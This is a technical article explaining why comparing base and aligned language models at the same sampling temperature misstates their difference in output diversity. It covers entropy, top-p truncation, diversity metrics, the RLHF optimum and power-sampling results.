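# Why equal sampling temperature is not an equal footing for base and aligned language models

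## Temperature, entropy and output diversity

Output diversity is the variety among the texts a language model generates from the same prompt. It matters to a writer who wants ten different story ideas, and to a programmer who samples a hundred candidate solutions and keeps whichever one passes the tests. Many studies report that alignment training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, reduces this variety. Researchers usually compare the model before and after this training at the same temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each word. Whether that comparison is fair depends on how temperature changes a model's probabilities and on what counts as variety.

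### Sampling one token at a time

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the network takes the prompt and the text so far and computes a score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The sampling program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, until it draws a token that marks the end of the output. For a prompt $x$ and an output of $N$ tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_N$, the probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities at each step:

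$$P(y_{1:N} \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} P(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1})$$

Each sampled token becomes part of the context for later tokens, so two runs that differ in their third word may have little in common by the end.

A base model has only been pretrained to predict the next token on a very large body of text. An aligned model is a base model trained further by instruction tuning (imitating example answers to instructions), preference tuning (raising the probability of preferred answers over rejected ones) or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) makes much the same distinction, using Llama-2-13B as its example of a base model and Llama-2-13B-Chat as the corresponding aligned model.

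"Post-trained" is a broader term than "aligned" because it also covers reinforcement learning on checkable answers, where the reward comes from comparing a maths answer with a known solution or running a program's tests. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an openly released model family with three stages of base training, followed by supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The developers released a checkpoint for each post-training stage, which makes it easy to compare the models before and after each one. They also released "RL-Zero" models, trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The RL-Zero models for mathematics and code are post-trained but not aligned in the narrower sense.

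### Temperature and top-p

Temperature, written $T$, is the number by which the sampling program divides every logit before the softmax. If $u_v$ is the logit of token $v$, then

$$P_T(v) = \frac{\exp(u_v / T)}{\sum_{w} \exp(u_w / T)}$$

Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, write the same operation in terms of probabilities. Temperature scaling raises each probability to the power $1/T$, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. At $T = 1$ the distribution doesn't change. Below 1, probability shifts from unlikely tokens to likely ones, and as $T$ approaches 0, the chance of drawing the most likely token approaches 1. Above 1, the distribution flattens, and at very high temperatures it approaches a uniform distribution over the entire vocabulary.

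Suppose the prompt asks for the name of a fruit and the model considers only four tokens. Squaring the probabilities gives the row for $T = 0.5$, and taking square roots gives the row for $T = 2$.

| Temperature | apple | banana | mango | fig |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

Real vocabularies are far larger, and that creates a problem which temperature alone handles badly. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found that sampling from the full distribution of GPT-2 produced incoherent text. They blamed an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each with a low probability, which together turn up too often. Their remedy was nucleus sampling, also known as top-p. The program keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens $V^{(p)}$ whose probabilities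 sum to at least a threshold $p$,

$$\sum_{v \in V^{(p)}} P(v) \ge p,$$

then sets every other token to zero and divides the surviving probabilities by their sum. With $p = 0.9$ and $T = 1$, the fruit example keeps apple, banana and mango, with new probabilities of about 0.56, 0.28 and 0.17, and fig drops out. The size of the set changes from step to step with the shape of the distribution. Holtzman and colleagues put the usual range at one to a thousand candidates.

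Inference engines, the programs that run the models, by default apply temperature before choosing the candidate set, according to *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026). In the fruit example, a top-p threshold of 0.9 then admits two tokens at $T = 0.5$, three at $T = 1$ and all four at $T = 2$. A higher temperature therefore both evens out the probabilities inside the nucleus and lets more tokens in. An engine that chose the set at $T = 1$ and only then applied the temperature would admit three tokens every time. With the default order, the number of tokens that "top-p 0.9" admits depends on the temperature, the model and the position in the text.

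### Token entropy and branching factor

Temperature and top-p are settings of the sampler. To say how random the resulting draws are, one needs a property of the distribution itself, and the standard one is entropy. For a single next-token distribution $P$,

$$H = -\sum_{v} P(v) \log P(v)$$

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero when one token is certain and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of tokens, when all are equally likely. The fruit distribution has four tokens, so its maximum entropy is 1.39 nats. Its entropy is 0.82 nats at $T = 0.5$, 1.21 at $T = 1$ and 1.34 at $T = 2$.

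Token entropy in the studies below is usually an average of $H$ over the positions of many sampled outputs. Some researchers compute it from the model's full distribution and others from the distribution that remains after truncation. Yang and colleagues use the truncated distribution because the tokens are sampled from it. In the fruit example, a threshold of 0.9 at $T = 1$ lowers the entropy from 1.21 to 0.98 nats without changing the model.

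The branching factor is the exponential of the average token entropy:

$$B = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N} H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)\right)$$

Here $H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)$ is the entropy of the whole output, and dividing by the length $N$ gives the average per token. Yang and colleagues derive the formula by treating generation as a path through a tree that branches at every token. The real tree is irregular, so they replace it with a balanced one of the same depth and total entropy. A balanced tree with $B$ branches at each fork has $B^N$ leaves, so $B$ is the effective number of next tokens. The fruit distribution at $T = 1$ has a branching factor of 3.35, which means it is about as uncertain as a uniform choice among three and a third tokens. Small differences compound over a long text. Over ten tokens, a branching factor of 2 corresponds to 1,024 equally likely outputs, and a branching factor of 1.2 to about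 six.

The tree of possible outputs is too large to enumerate, so Yang and colleagues estimate the branching factor from 50 sampled outputs per prompt. For short outputs, they compute the entropy at every step. For long ones, they use the average negative log-probability of the sampled tokens, which takes much less computation and converges to the average entropy along the output as the text gets longer.

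### Diversity among several outputs

Token entropy describes single steps, but a reader of ten answers to one question cares how much the complete answers differ. This can be measured by drawing several outputs for the same prompt, scoring how much they differ, and averaging the score over many prompts. In *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026) call this per-input diversity, the kind relevant here, and distinguish it from across-input diversity, which takes one output for each of many prompts.

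Self-BLEU measures how much a set of outputs overlaps in wording. BLEU, originally a machine translation score, measures how many word sequences a text shares with a set of reference texts. *Texygen* (2018) introduced Self-BLEU, which computes the BLEU score of each output with the other outputs as references, then averages the results. A higher Self-BLEU therefore means less diversity, so many researchers report one minus Self-BLEU to make higher numbers mean more diversity.

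Embedding distance is meant to measure difference in content. A separate network turns each output into a vector $e_i$, placing texts of similar meaning close together, and the score for $K$ outputs is the average cosine distance over all pairs:

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

The number of clusters is the number of meaningfully different outputs. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) puts two outputs in different clusters if a user who has seen one would still benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new character names counts as the same story. A classifier applies this criterion automatically, and its results matched human labels on 79% of test pairs.

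The Vendi score gives an effective number of dissimilar outputs without sorting them into groups. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, fill a $K \times K$ matrix with the similarity of every pair of outputs, divide it by $K$, and take the exponential of the entropy of its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

The score is 1 when all outputs are identical and $K$ when no two have anything in common.

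These measures can give very different results for the same texts. For example, ten outputs might consist of five copies of one story and five copies of an unrelated one. If the two stories have a cosine similarity of zero, there are two clusters, the Vendi score is 2 and the embedding distance is about 0.56. But Self-BLEU takes its worst possible value, 1, because every output has an exact copy among its references. Ten paraphrases of a single story would instead score fairly well on diversity of wording and very low on diversity of content.

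When a prompt has a definite answer, one can measure diversity from the final answers alone, ignoring the wording. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) defines answer entropy as $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, where $p_j$ is the share of samples that end in answer $j$. For free text, *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) first groups outputs that mean the same thing and then computes the entropy over meanings. In *The Invisible Leash* (2025), Wu, Xuan and colleagues found that after reinforcement learning on checkable answers, some models had higher average token entropy but lower answer entropy, meaning that their samples agreed more on the final answer.

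Finally, pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing $n \ge k$ samples for each problem, counting the $c$ correct ones, and averaging

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

over the problems. With ten samples of which two are correct, pass@5 comes to 0.78. The tempting shortcut of putting the observed success rate into $1 - (1 - 0.2)^5$ gives 0.67, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. Strictly speaking pass@k is a measure of success. It serves as a measure of useful diversity because extra samples help only if they differ from the failed ones and some of the different ones are right.

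That last condition is missing from the other measures, which is a reason for care with all of them. Text made of random tokens has very high entropy and scores as extremely diverse on Self-BLEU. Verine and colleagues therefore separate two properties that a target distribution, such as human language, lets one check. Precision is the share of a model's outputs that are plausible under the target, and recall is the share of the target that the model's outputs cover. Softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so tokens that break the rules of the language always keep a little, and a high temperature gives them more. Verine and colleagues prove that, up to a constant, neither precision nor recall at temperature $T$ can exceed

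$$\frac{|\mathrm{Supp}(P)|}{V^L}\, e^{ZL/T},$$

where $|\mathrm{Supp}(P)|$ is the number of acceptable sequences of length $L$, $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $Z$ is the largest gap between two logits. As $T$ grows the exponential tends to 1, and what remains is the fraction of all possible token strings that are acceptable language, which is close to nothing. In the simplified case that they work out in full, recall commonly rises with temperature at first, peaks, and then settles below its value at $T = 1$. More entropy buys more coverage only up to a point.

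### What to hold equal

All of these scores depend on the sampler as well as the model. At $T = 0$, every sample is the same, so the Vendi score is 1 and pass@100 equals pass@1. For higher temperatures, *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) expresses the chance of solving a question in one attempt as a function of temperature, $P(T)$, so the chance of solving it within $k$ attempts is $1 - (1 - P(T))^k$. Even a single model may have no one best temperature. Chen and colleagues found that a 679-million-parameter code model did best at $T = 0.2$ on pass@1 and at $T = 0.8$ on pass@100.

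A diversity score thus describes a model together with its sampling settings. Wu and colleagues define the distribution they evaluate as the one produced by the model and its decoding protocol, "including temperature and any truncation". Comparing the diversity of two models therefore requires first deciding what should be the same for both.

The usual decision is to use the same settings. Zhang and colleagues sampled twenty models at $T = 1$, which they regard as the best case for diversity because most commercial interfaces default to lower temperatures or to nucleus sampling. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled every Olmo 3 checkpoint at $T = 0.6$ with top-p 0.95, although the recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0, because they wanted a controlled comparison. But aligned models tend to have sharper next-token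 distributions than their base models, as if training had already turned the temperature down (their implicit temperature), and the same $T$ then leaves the two with different amounts of randomness. Comparative studies follow one of four designs:

- In a temperature-matched comparison, both models run at the same temperature and the same top-p.
- In an entropy-matched comparison, the researcher adjusts one model's temperature until its measured entropy equals the other's.
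- In a temperature sweep, each model runs at many temperatures, and the researcher compares the resulting curves of quality against diversity.
- In a tuned-per-model comparison, each model runs at the setting that works best for it or that its developers recommend.

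## What one temperature does to a flat and a sharp distribution

Suppose a prompt asks for the name of a colour and the vocabulary has only four tokens. A base model gives blue a probability of 0.4, green 0.3, red 0.2 and grey 0.1. Alignment training then triples every logit and does nothing else. This cubes each probability and divides it by the sum of the cubes, so the aligned model ranks the colours in the same order but gives blue 0.64, green 0.27, red 0.08 and grey 0.01.

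The table compares the two models at four shared temperatures. "Effective tokens" is the branching factor for this single step.

| Temperature | Base (blue, green, red, grey) | Aligned (blue, green, red, grey) | Effective tokens, base | Effective tokens, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.53, 0.30, 0.13, 0.03 | 0.84, 0.15, 0.01, 0.00 | 2.94 | 1.63 |
| 1 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.64, 0.27, 0.08, 0.01 | 3.60 | 2.43 |
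| 2 | 0.33, 0.28, 0.23, 0.16 | 0.47, 0.31, 0.17, 0.06 | 3.88 | 3.26 |
| 3 | 0.30, 0.27, 0.24, 0.19 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 3.94 | 3.60 |

The base model has 80% more effective tokens than the aligned model at $T = 0.5$, 48% more at $T = 1$ and 19% more at $T = 2$. Two researchers who measured this pair correctly, one at $T = 0.5$ and the other at $T = 2$, would report losses of very different sizes. The gap disappears near $T = 0$, where both models always answer blue, and at very high temperatures, where both choose evenly among the four colours. The absolute difference in effective tokens is largest near $T = 0.6$, the setting Karouzos and colleagues used for the Olmo 3 checkpoints.

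If every position in a text looked like this one, the base model would have about 50 times as many effective ten-token outputs as the aligned model at $T = 1$. The factor would be about 360 at $T = 0.5$ and about six at $T = 2$.

The last row of the table shows the aligned model at $T = 3$ with exactly the base model's original probabilities. In general, if training multiplies all logits by $c$, then

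$$P^{\text{aligned}}_{T} = P^{\text{base}}_{T/c}.$$

Comparing these two models at the same temperature therefore means comparing the base model with a cooler copy of itself. The aligned model has an implicit temperature of $1/c$, here one third, so at $T = 1$ it behaves as the base model would at $T = 1/3$. Before chat models existed, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) warned in *Language GANs Falling Short* that text generators may differ in this way. A user who can't change the temperature still gets less variety from the aligned model, but one who can change it can recover the lost variety by raising it, as long as training did nothing but rescale the logits.

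*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports a quick calibration experiment that gives an early sign that RLHF partly rescales a model's logits in practice. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives a probability of 70%, about 70% are correct. A model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless looked badly calibrated at its normal temperature, but a single setting of $T = 2.5$ largely fixed the problem on several evaluation tasks. If the base model was well calibrated and training only rescaled its logits, training had the same effect as running the base model at a temperature of about 0.4. Calibration is a limited test of rescaling, though, because a model can have the right level of confidence and still choose different words from the base model.

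### Top-p and the long tail

A shared nucleus threshold adds to the difference. At $T = 1$, a top-p of 0.95 keeps all four of the base model's colours, because the three most likely add up to only 0.9. The aligned model's top three add up to 0.99, so top-p removes grey and it can never be sampled. This leaves the aligned model with 2.32 effective tokens, compared with 3.60 for the base model.

Raising the aligned model's temperature to 3 brings grey back if the program applies temperature before top-p, the usual order. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* reports that llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on ordinary computers, does the reverse by default. In that order, top-p first removes grey, and temperature then spreads the probability over the other three tokens as 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22. This gives 2.89 effective tokens, well short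 of 3.60. Truncation rules such as top-k and top-$n\sigma$ avoid the problem because they would admit the same tokens from the base model and from its rescaled copy at any temperature. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and top-$n\sigma$ keeps those whose logits lie within $n$ standard deviations of the highest.

High temperatures can drive the two models apart when the vocabulary has a long tail of tokens that make no sense in context, as real vocabularies do. The four-colour vocabulary has no such tail, so it misleadingly suggests that high temperatures bring the models together. Suppose the four colours share 99.9% of the base model's probability in the same proportions as before, and 100,000 other tokens share the remaining 0.1% equally, so that each has a probability of one in a hundred million. At $T = 1$ the tail hardly matters, raising the base model's effective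 tokens from 3.60 to 3.66. At $T = 1.5$ the tail has 23% of the probability. At $T = 2$ it has 84%, the base model has about 30,000 effective tokens, and top-p 0.95 keeps about 94,000 tokens.

With its logits tripled, the aligned model has less than a millionth of its probability in the tail at $T = 2$, and it still has 3.26 effective tokens. It would need $T = 6$ to break down the way the base model does at $T = 2$. Comparing the two models at $T = 2$ would therefore show an enormous apparent loss of diversity, but nearly all of the difference would be noise that only the base model produces.

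The tail grows in the same way in real models. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem* reports that at one step in a story by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, top-p 0.9 kept 4 tokens at $T = 1$ and 51,845 at $T = 2$. Across ten models, the median number of tokens kept rose from 2 to about 90,000. At $T = 2$, coding agents using top-p resolved none of 100 software issues, while the same agents using top-$n\sigma$ resolved between 46 and 62 in one set of tests.

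The temperature at which this happens varies by model. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested thirteen openly available models on grade-school maths problems and on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions from many subjects. Without truncation, six of the models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, and the other seven lost at most 10. The six models lost points because they ran on to the length limit or never stated an answer, not because they chose wrong answers more often.

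Llama-3.1-8B and Hermes-3-8B are the most useful pair in La Rosa's study because they share a base model and differ only in post-training. Llama lost 38 points and Hermes 19. How well a model tolerates high temperatures therefore depends partly on its post-training, and a shared temperature of 1.3 may ruin one model's output without harming another's. Choosing a temperature to equalise entropy carries a related risk, because a little probability spread over a very long tail can raise entropy as much as a more even choice among sensible words.

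### When training does more than rescale

So far the aligned model has ranked the colours as the base model does. If we swap its probabilities for green and red, blue has 0.64, green 0.08, red 0.27 and grey 0.01. The entropy is unchanged, and at $T = 3$ it again equals the base model's. But the probabilities at $T = 3$ are now 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, with red ahead of green. No temperature can restore the base model's order, because dividing all logits by the same positive number never changes their order. The difference that remains after matching the entropy is modest, a shift of 0.1 from green to red, but it changes how often each colour is sampled, and comparing entropies alone would miss it.

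In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether post-training changes which next token ranks first. They trained a copy of Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter base model, with reinforcement learning on maths problems that have checkable answers. They then ran both models on the same text and compared the most likely next token at each position. The models disagreed at about 4% of positions, whereas they would have disagreed at none if training had only rescaled the next-token logits.

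Training may also rescale logits by different amounts at different positions. Suppose the base model has the original four-colour distribution at two positions in a text, and training triples the logits at the first and leaves the second unchanged. A temperature of about 2.1 raises the aligned model's average entropy to the base model's 1.28 nats, but neither position matches. The first has an entropy of 1.20 nats and is still too predictable, while the second has 1.36 and is now too random.

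*Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) starts from the possibility that RLHF may disturb calibration more on some topics than on others. It adds a small network that predicts a separate temperature for each token from the model's internal features. This improved the calibration of RLHF-trained models by 10 to 50% on average. A single implicit temperature for a model is therefore best read as an average over positions.

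### What RLHF aims for

Theory gives a more exact answer to when alignment training amounts to a change of temperature. RLHF usually starts from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, often one that has already gone through instruction tuning, and looks for a new model $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

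Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for output $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over outputs drawn from $\pi$, and the number $\beta$ sets its weight. If training could reach any distribution at all, the best one would be

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)}{Z(x)},$$

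where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, solve this equation for $r$ and substitute it into the objective, which becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi^*)$. The first part doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$.

A temperature change applied to whole outputs would instead give a distribution proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ as the inverse temperature. Setting the two expressions equal and taking logarithms shows what the reward would have to be:

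$$r(x,y) = \beta(\alpha - 1) \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

So the optimum is a pure temperature change only if the reward is proportional to the reference model's own log-probability, apart from that constant. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, prove the case in which the reward is exactly the log-probability, where $\alpha = 1 + 1/\beta$. In the colour example, with the base model as the reference and $\beta = 0.1$, rewards of 0.28 for blue, 0.22 for green, 0.14 for red and 0 for grey would produce the tripled logits. This would be a strange reward to choose, since it favours what the model was already likely to say.

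Rewards that encode anything else change the ranking or the spacing. Suppose blue and red are correct and earn a reward of 1, green and grey are wrong and earn 0, and $\beta = 0.5$. The optimum gives blue 0.61, green 0.06, red 0.31 and grey 0.02, close to the swapped distribution above. Blue remains twice as likely as red, as it was in the base model, because the two have the same reward. Tripling the logits would have made it eight times as likely. The optimum has less entropy than the base model only because the wrong answers are less likely.

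*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) calculates that with $\beta = 0.1$, an 80 to 20 split among raters becomes a 99.9999% probability for the more popular of two answers that are equally likely under the reference model. This sharpening is extreme, but it applies to the raters' preferences rather than to the reference model's distribution.

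Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, combine the two effects in a "tempered and tilted" distribution proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha} \exp(\lambda r)$, where $\alpha$ is the inverse temperature and $\lambda$ the strength of the reward. Adding a multiple of the reference log-probability to the reward has the same effect as changing the reference model's temperature before applying the reward. A real reward model probably both tempers and tilts, because people often like fluent and expected text but also have preferences that the base model doesn't share. Sampling the aligned model at a higher temperature weakens both effects together, so it can't undo the tempering without also weakening the tilt.

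### One token at a time or whole texts

The formula for the optimum applies to whole outputs, whereas temperature acts on one token at a time, so the two operations differ even when the exponent is the same. For example, a base model might open its answer in two ways. Opening A has a probability of 0.4 and one continuation. Opening B has a probability of 0.6 and six equally likely continuations, so each complete text that starts with B has a probability of 0.1.

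Token-level temperature at $T = 0.5$ squares the probabilities at each step, so A's probability at the first step falls from $0.4$ in the base model to $0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36) = 0.31$. Sequence-level temperature squares the probabilities of whole texts, which raises A's probability to $0.16 / (0.16 + 6 \times 0.01) = 0.73$, because the text that begins with A is the most probable single text in the base model.

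Lowering the token-level temperature can increase the variety of complete texts. The base model here has 5.74 effective texts. Squaring the probabilities token by token raises that to 6.41, because it moves probability from the single A text to the six B texts and makes all seven more equally likely. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts lowers it to 2.93. At $T = 0.2$, the token-level method makes each B text more likely than the A text (0.147 against 0.116), whereas sequence-level temperature never changes which texts are more likely.

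Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, show exactly how the two are related. Under sequence-level sharpening with exponent $\alpha$, the probability of the next token is

$$P(x_t) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t})^{\alpha} \, \zeta(x_t), \qquad \zeta(x_t) = \sum_{\text{futures}} p(\text{future} \mid x_{<t}, x_t)^{\alpha}.$$

The first factor is ordinary low-temperature sampling. The second favours tokens that lead to a few likely continuations over tokens that lead to many unlikely ones. The second factor is 1 for opening A and $6 \times (1/6)^2 = 1/6$ for opening B, so the odds of A against B are six times higher than under token-level temperature.

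Tomihari and Sato express this ratio through Rényi entropy, a relative of ordinary entropy defined as $H_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \log \sum p^{\alpha}$. The odds of A against B differ between the two methods by a factor of

$$\exp\left((\alpha - 1)\left(H_\alpha(\text{futures of B}) - H_\alpha(\text{futures of A})\right)\right).$$

With $\alpha = 2$ the two entropies are $\log 6$ and 0, and the factor is again six. No rule that uses only the next-token probabilities can reproduce it, because two tokens with the same probability may have very different continuations.

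This means that changing the temperature may not undo alignment training. Suppose training squared the probabilities of whole texts, so that the new model chooses A with a probability of 0.73. Sampling it at $T = 2$ lowers A to 0.62, not to the original 0.4. No temperature gets A below 0.5, because even a very high one only makes the two openings equally likely. At that point there are still only 4.9 effective texts, compared with 5.74 for the base model. So even a model that is exactly a sharpened copy of its base may have no token-level temperature at which it matches the base.

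The example also changes how to read the 4% disagreement about the top token that Zhang, Lu and colleagues found. The more likely first token is B in the base model, but A after sequence-level squaring. The disagreement is therefore compatible with sequence-level sharpening, though token-level rescaling alone cannot explain it.

### Power sampling

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tests the sequence-level version by sharpening a base model without training it and comparing the result with a model trained by reinforcement learning. Its method, power sampling, targets the power distribution $p^{\alpha}$ over whole texts. Calculating this distribution exactly would require a sum over every possible text, so power sampling approximates it with a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) method, which makes repeated random changes to a draft.

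The sampler first generates a block of 192 tokens with the base model at $T = 0.25$. It then picks a random position in the text so far, regenerates everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version with a probability that depends on how likely each version is under the base model. After ten such attempts it moves on to the next block, up to a limit of 3,072 tokens. Karan and Du used $\alpha = 4$, which gave the best accuracy. The procedure uses no reward or correct answer, and it generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

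The comparison was with versions of the same models trained on maths problems with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to a question against one another. The table gives pass@1 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics (MATH500), short programming tasks (HumanEval) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
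|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, token-level $T = 0.25$ | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, power sampling, $\alpha = 4$ | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO-trained model | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH500, lowering the base model's temperature recovered two thirds of the apparent benefit of GRPO, and power sampling recovered 87%. At least for this model and benchmark, then, much of the gap between the base and trained models at their normal settings is a difference in sharpness. On HumanEval, which was outside GRPO's training, power sampling did better than GRPO.

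The comparison changes with more samples. Karan and Du found that the GRPO model's pass@k on MATH500 levelled off as $k$ grew, while power sampling outperformed it for every $k$ above 1 and eventually matched the base model. Ji and colleagues found a similar pattern for up to 16 samples, using a faster approximation that estimates the look-ahead factor from short trial continuations. They also measured how often answers repeated across eight attempts at each of 100 problems. The rate was 58.3% for the base model at $T = 0.25$, 62.5% for power sampling and 83.3% for GRPO. *Power-SMC* (2026), which uses a third approximation, also reports that models trained with reinforcement learning stop benefiting from extra samples while power sampling keeps improving.

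These results suggest that GRPO narrowed the range of answers more than sharpening with $\alpha = 4$ does, but they don't show that GRPO did anything other than sharpen. The value $\alpha = 4$ wasn't chosen to match the trained model's entropy, and Karan and Du found that GRPO outputs cluster more tightly than power samples around the base model's most likely texts. A larger $\alpha$ might have reduced the difference in pass@k.

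Ji and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, a model that GRPO had already sharpened, at $T = 0.25$. Its MATH500 score fell from 49.2% to 41.2%, while its base model's score barely changed, from 36.2% to 36.6%. On GPQA, both models started at 33.3%, and the same setting raised the base model to 43.0% and lowered the trained one to 30.3%. Comparing the two only at 0.25 would suggest that reinforcement learning had helped much less with mathematics and had seriously harmed performance in science.

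The case for power sampling has since weakened. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found that existing samplers don't come close to the power distribution with realistic amounts of computation. The MCMC version almost always accepts a rewrite when the base model assigns it a higher probability, so it behaves like a search for probable texts. Power-SMC develops many drafts in parallel and repeatedly copies the better ones. In a run with 64 drafts, only six distinct beginnings remained. A simple alternative that keeps the most likely drafts every 64 tokens scored 70.0% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC.

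Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match $p^{\alpha}$ directly, using the log-probability reward derived above. This failed for the Qwen2.5-7B base model, whose outputs became far too short because every additional token lowers the probability of a text. Faithfully sharpening that model at the sequence level therefore does not make it reason better. The instruction-tuned version did benefit, scoring 78.4% on MATH500 compared with 75.4% for token-level $T = 0.25$. Its pass@k fell as $\alpha$ rose, as expected, but at large $k$ the mildest setting, $\alpha = 1.5$, did better than no sharpening. Apparently, a little sharpening can make some correct solutions likely enough to be sampled when they would otherwise be too rare. So sharpness alone can raise or lower pass@k.

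Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested power sampling on harder problems and against a stronger baseline, ordinary sampling at $T = 0.6$ with top-p 0.95. On MATH-500, this baseline already solved 71.1% of problems with Qwen3-4B-Base. Power sampling raised this to 73.5%, far below the 84.4% of the model trained with reinforcement learning. With eight attempts per problem, power sampling solved 400 of the 500 problems, slightly fewer than the baseline's 408. Karan and Du reported larger gains over sampling at $T = 1$, but their gains on MATH500 shrink to 3 to 8 percentage points when measured against low-temperature sampling.

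Power sampling did not consistently improve results on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition. On the 2024 problems, the four-billion-parameter model solved 10.0% with ordinary sampling, 9.6% with power sampling and 16.7% when it always took the most likely token. The trained model solved 23.1%. On 120 AIME problems from four years, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3% and pass@16 from 30.0% to 40.0%. A variant of power sampling that rewrote the text only at selected positions left pass@1 nearly unchanged at 9.8% and reduced pass@16 to 24.2%.

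The same team recovered most of the gain by copying a few of the trained model's token choices. Where the two models' most likely next tokens differed, they inserted the trained model's token, and the base model wrote the other 96% of the text. This solved 18.4% of the AIME problems on the first attempt. Part of the gain came from the trained model's first word, which was always "Alright". Forcing the base model to open with it raised its score from 10.0% to 13.2%. When the researchers kept that opening but inserted the base model's own most likely token where the models differed, the score reached only 14.7%, so taking the most likely token instead of sampling helped much less than using the trained model's choice.

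The AIME result doesn't rule out that some sharpening of the base model could match the trained one, because the samplers are inexact. It shows that neither a lower temperature nor the best-known substitute for sequence-level sharpening accounts for what this model learned. Karan and Du say in their conference slides that how far sharpening dominates "can depend on the setting". Sharpness explains most of the difference between the two models on easier problems when the base model is sampled at $T = 1$, but little of it on AIME when the base model is sampled at a lower temperature.

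## Measurements of how much sharper aligned models are

Yang and colleagues found that alignment typically divides a model's branching factor by between two and five, which lowers entropy by 0.7 to 1.6 nats per token. They compared base and aligned models from the Llama-2 and Llama-3 families on five tasks: answering MMLU exam questions, writing on a topic while avoiding banned words, and continuing news articles, story plots and strings of random tokens. They sampled every model at $T = 1$ with top-p 0.9. The difference is largest at the start of an output, where in some cases the branching factor was 12 for the base model and 1.2 for the aligned model.

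The ratio reached about ten for random strings and was smallest for the OLMo-2 models. Yang and colleagues regard their absolute figures as lower bounds, because 50 samples per prompt miss some of the rare, high-entropy outputs. They consider the ratios more reliable, but the true ratios may be somewhat larger because a base model has more rare outputs to miss.

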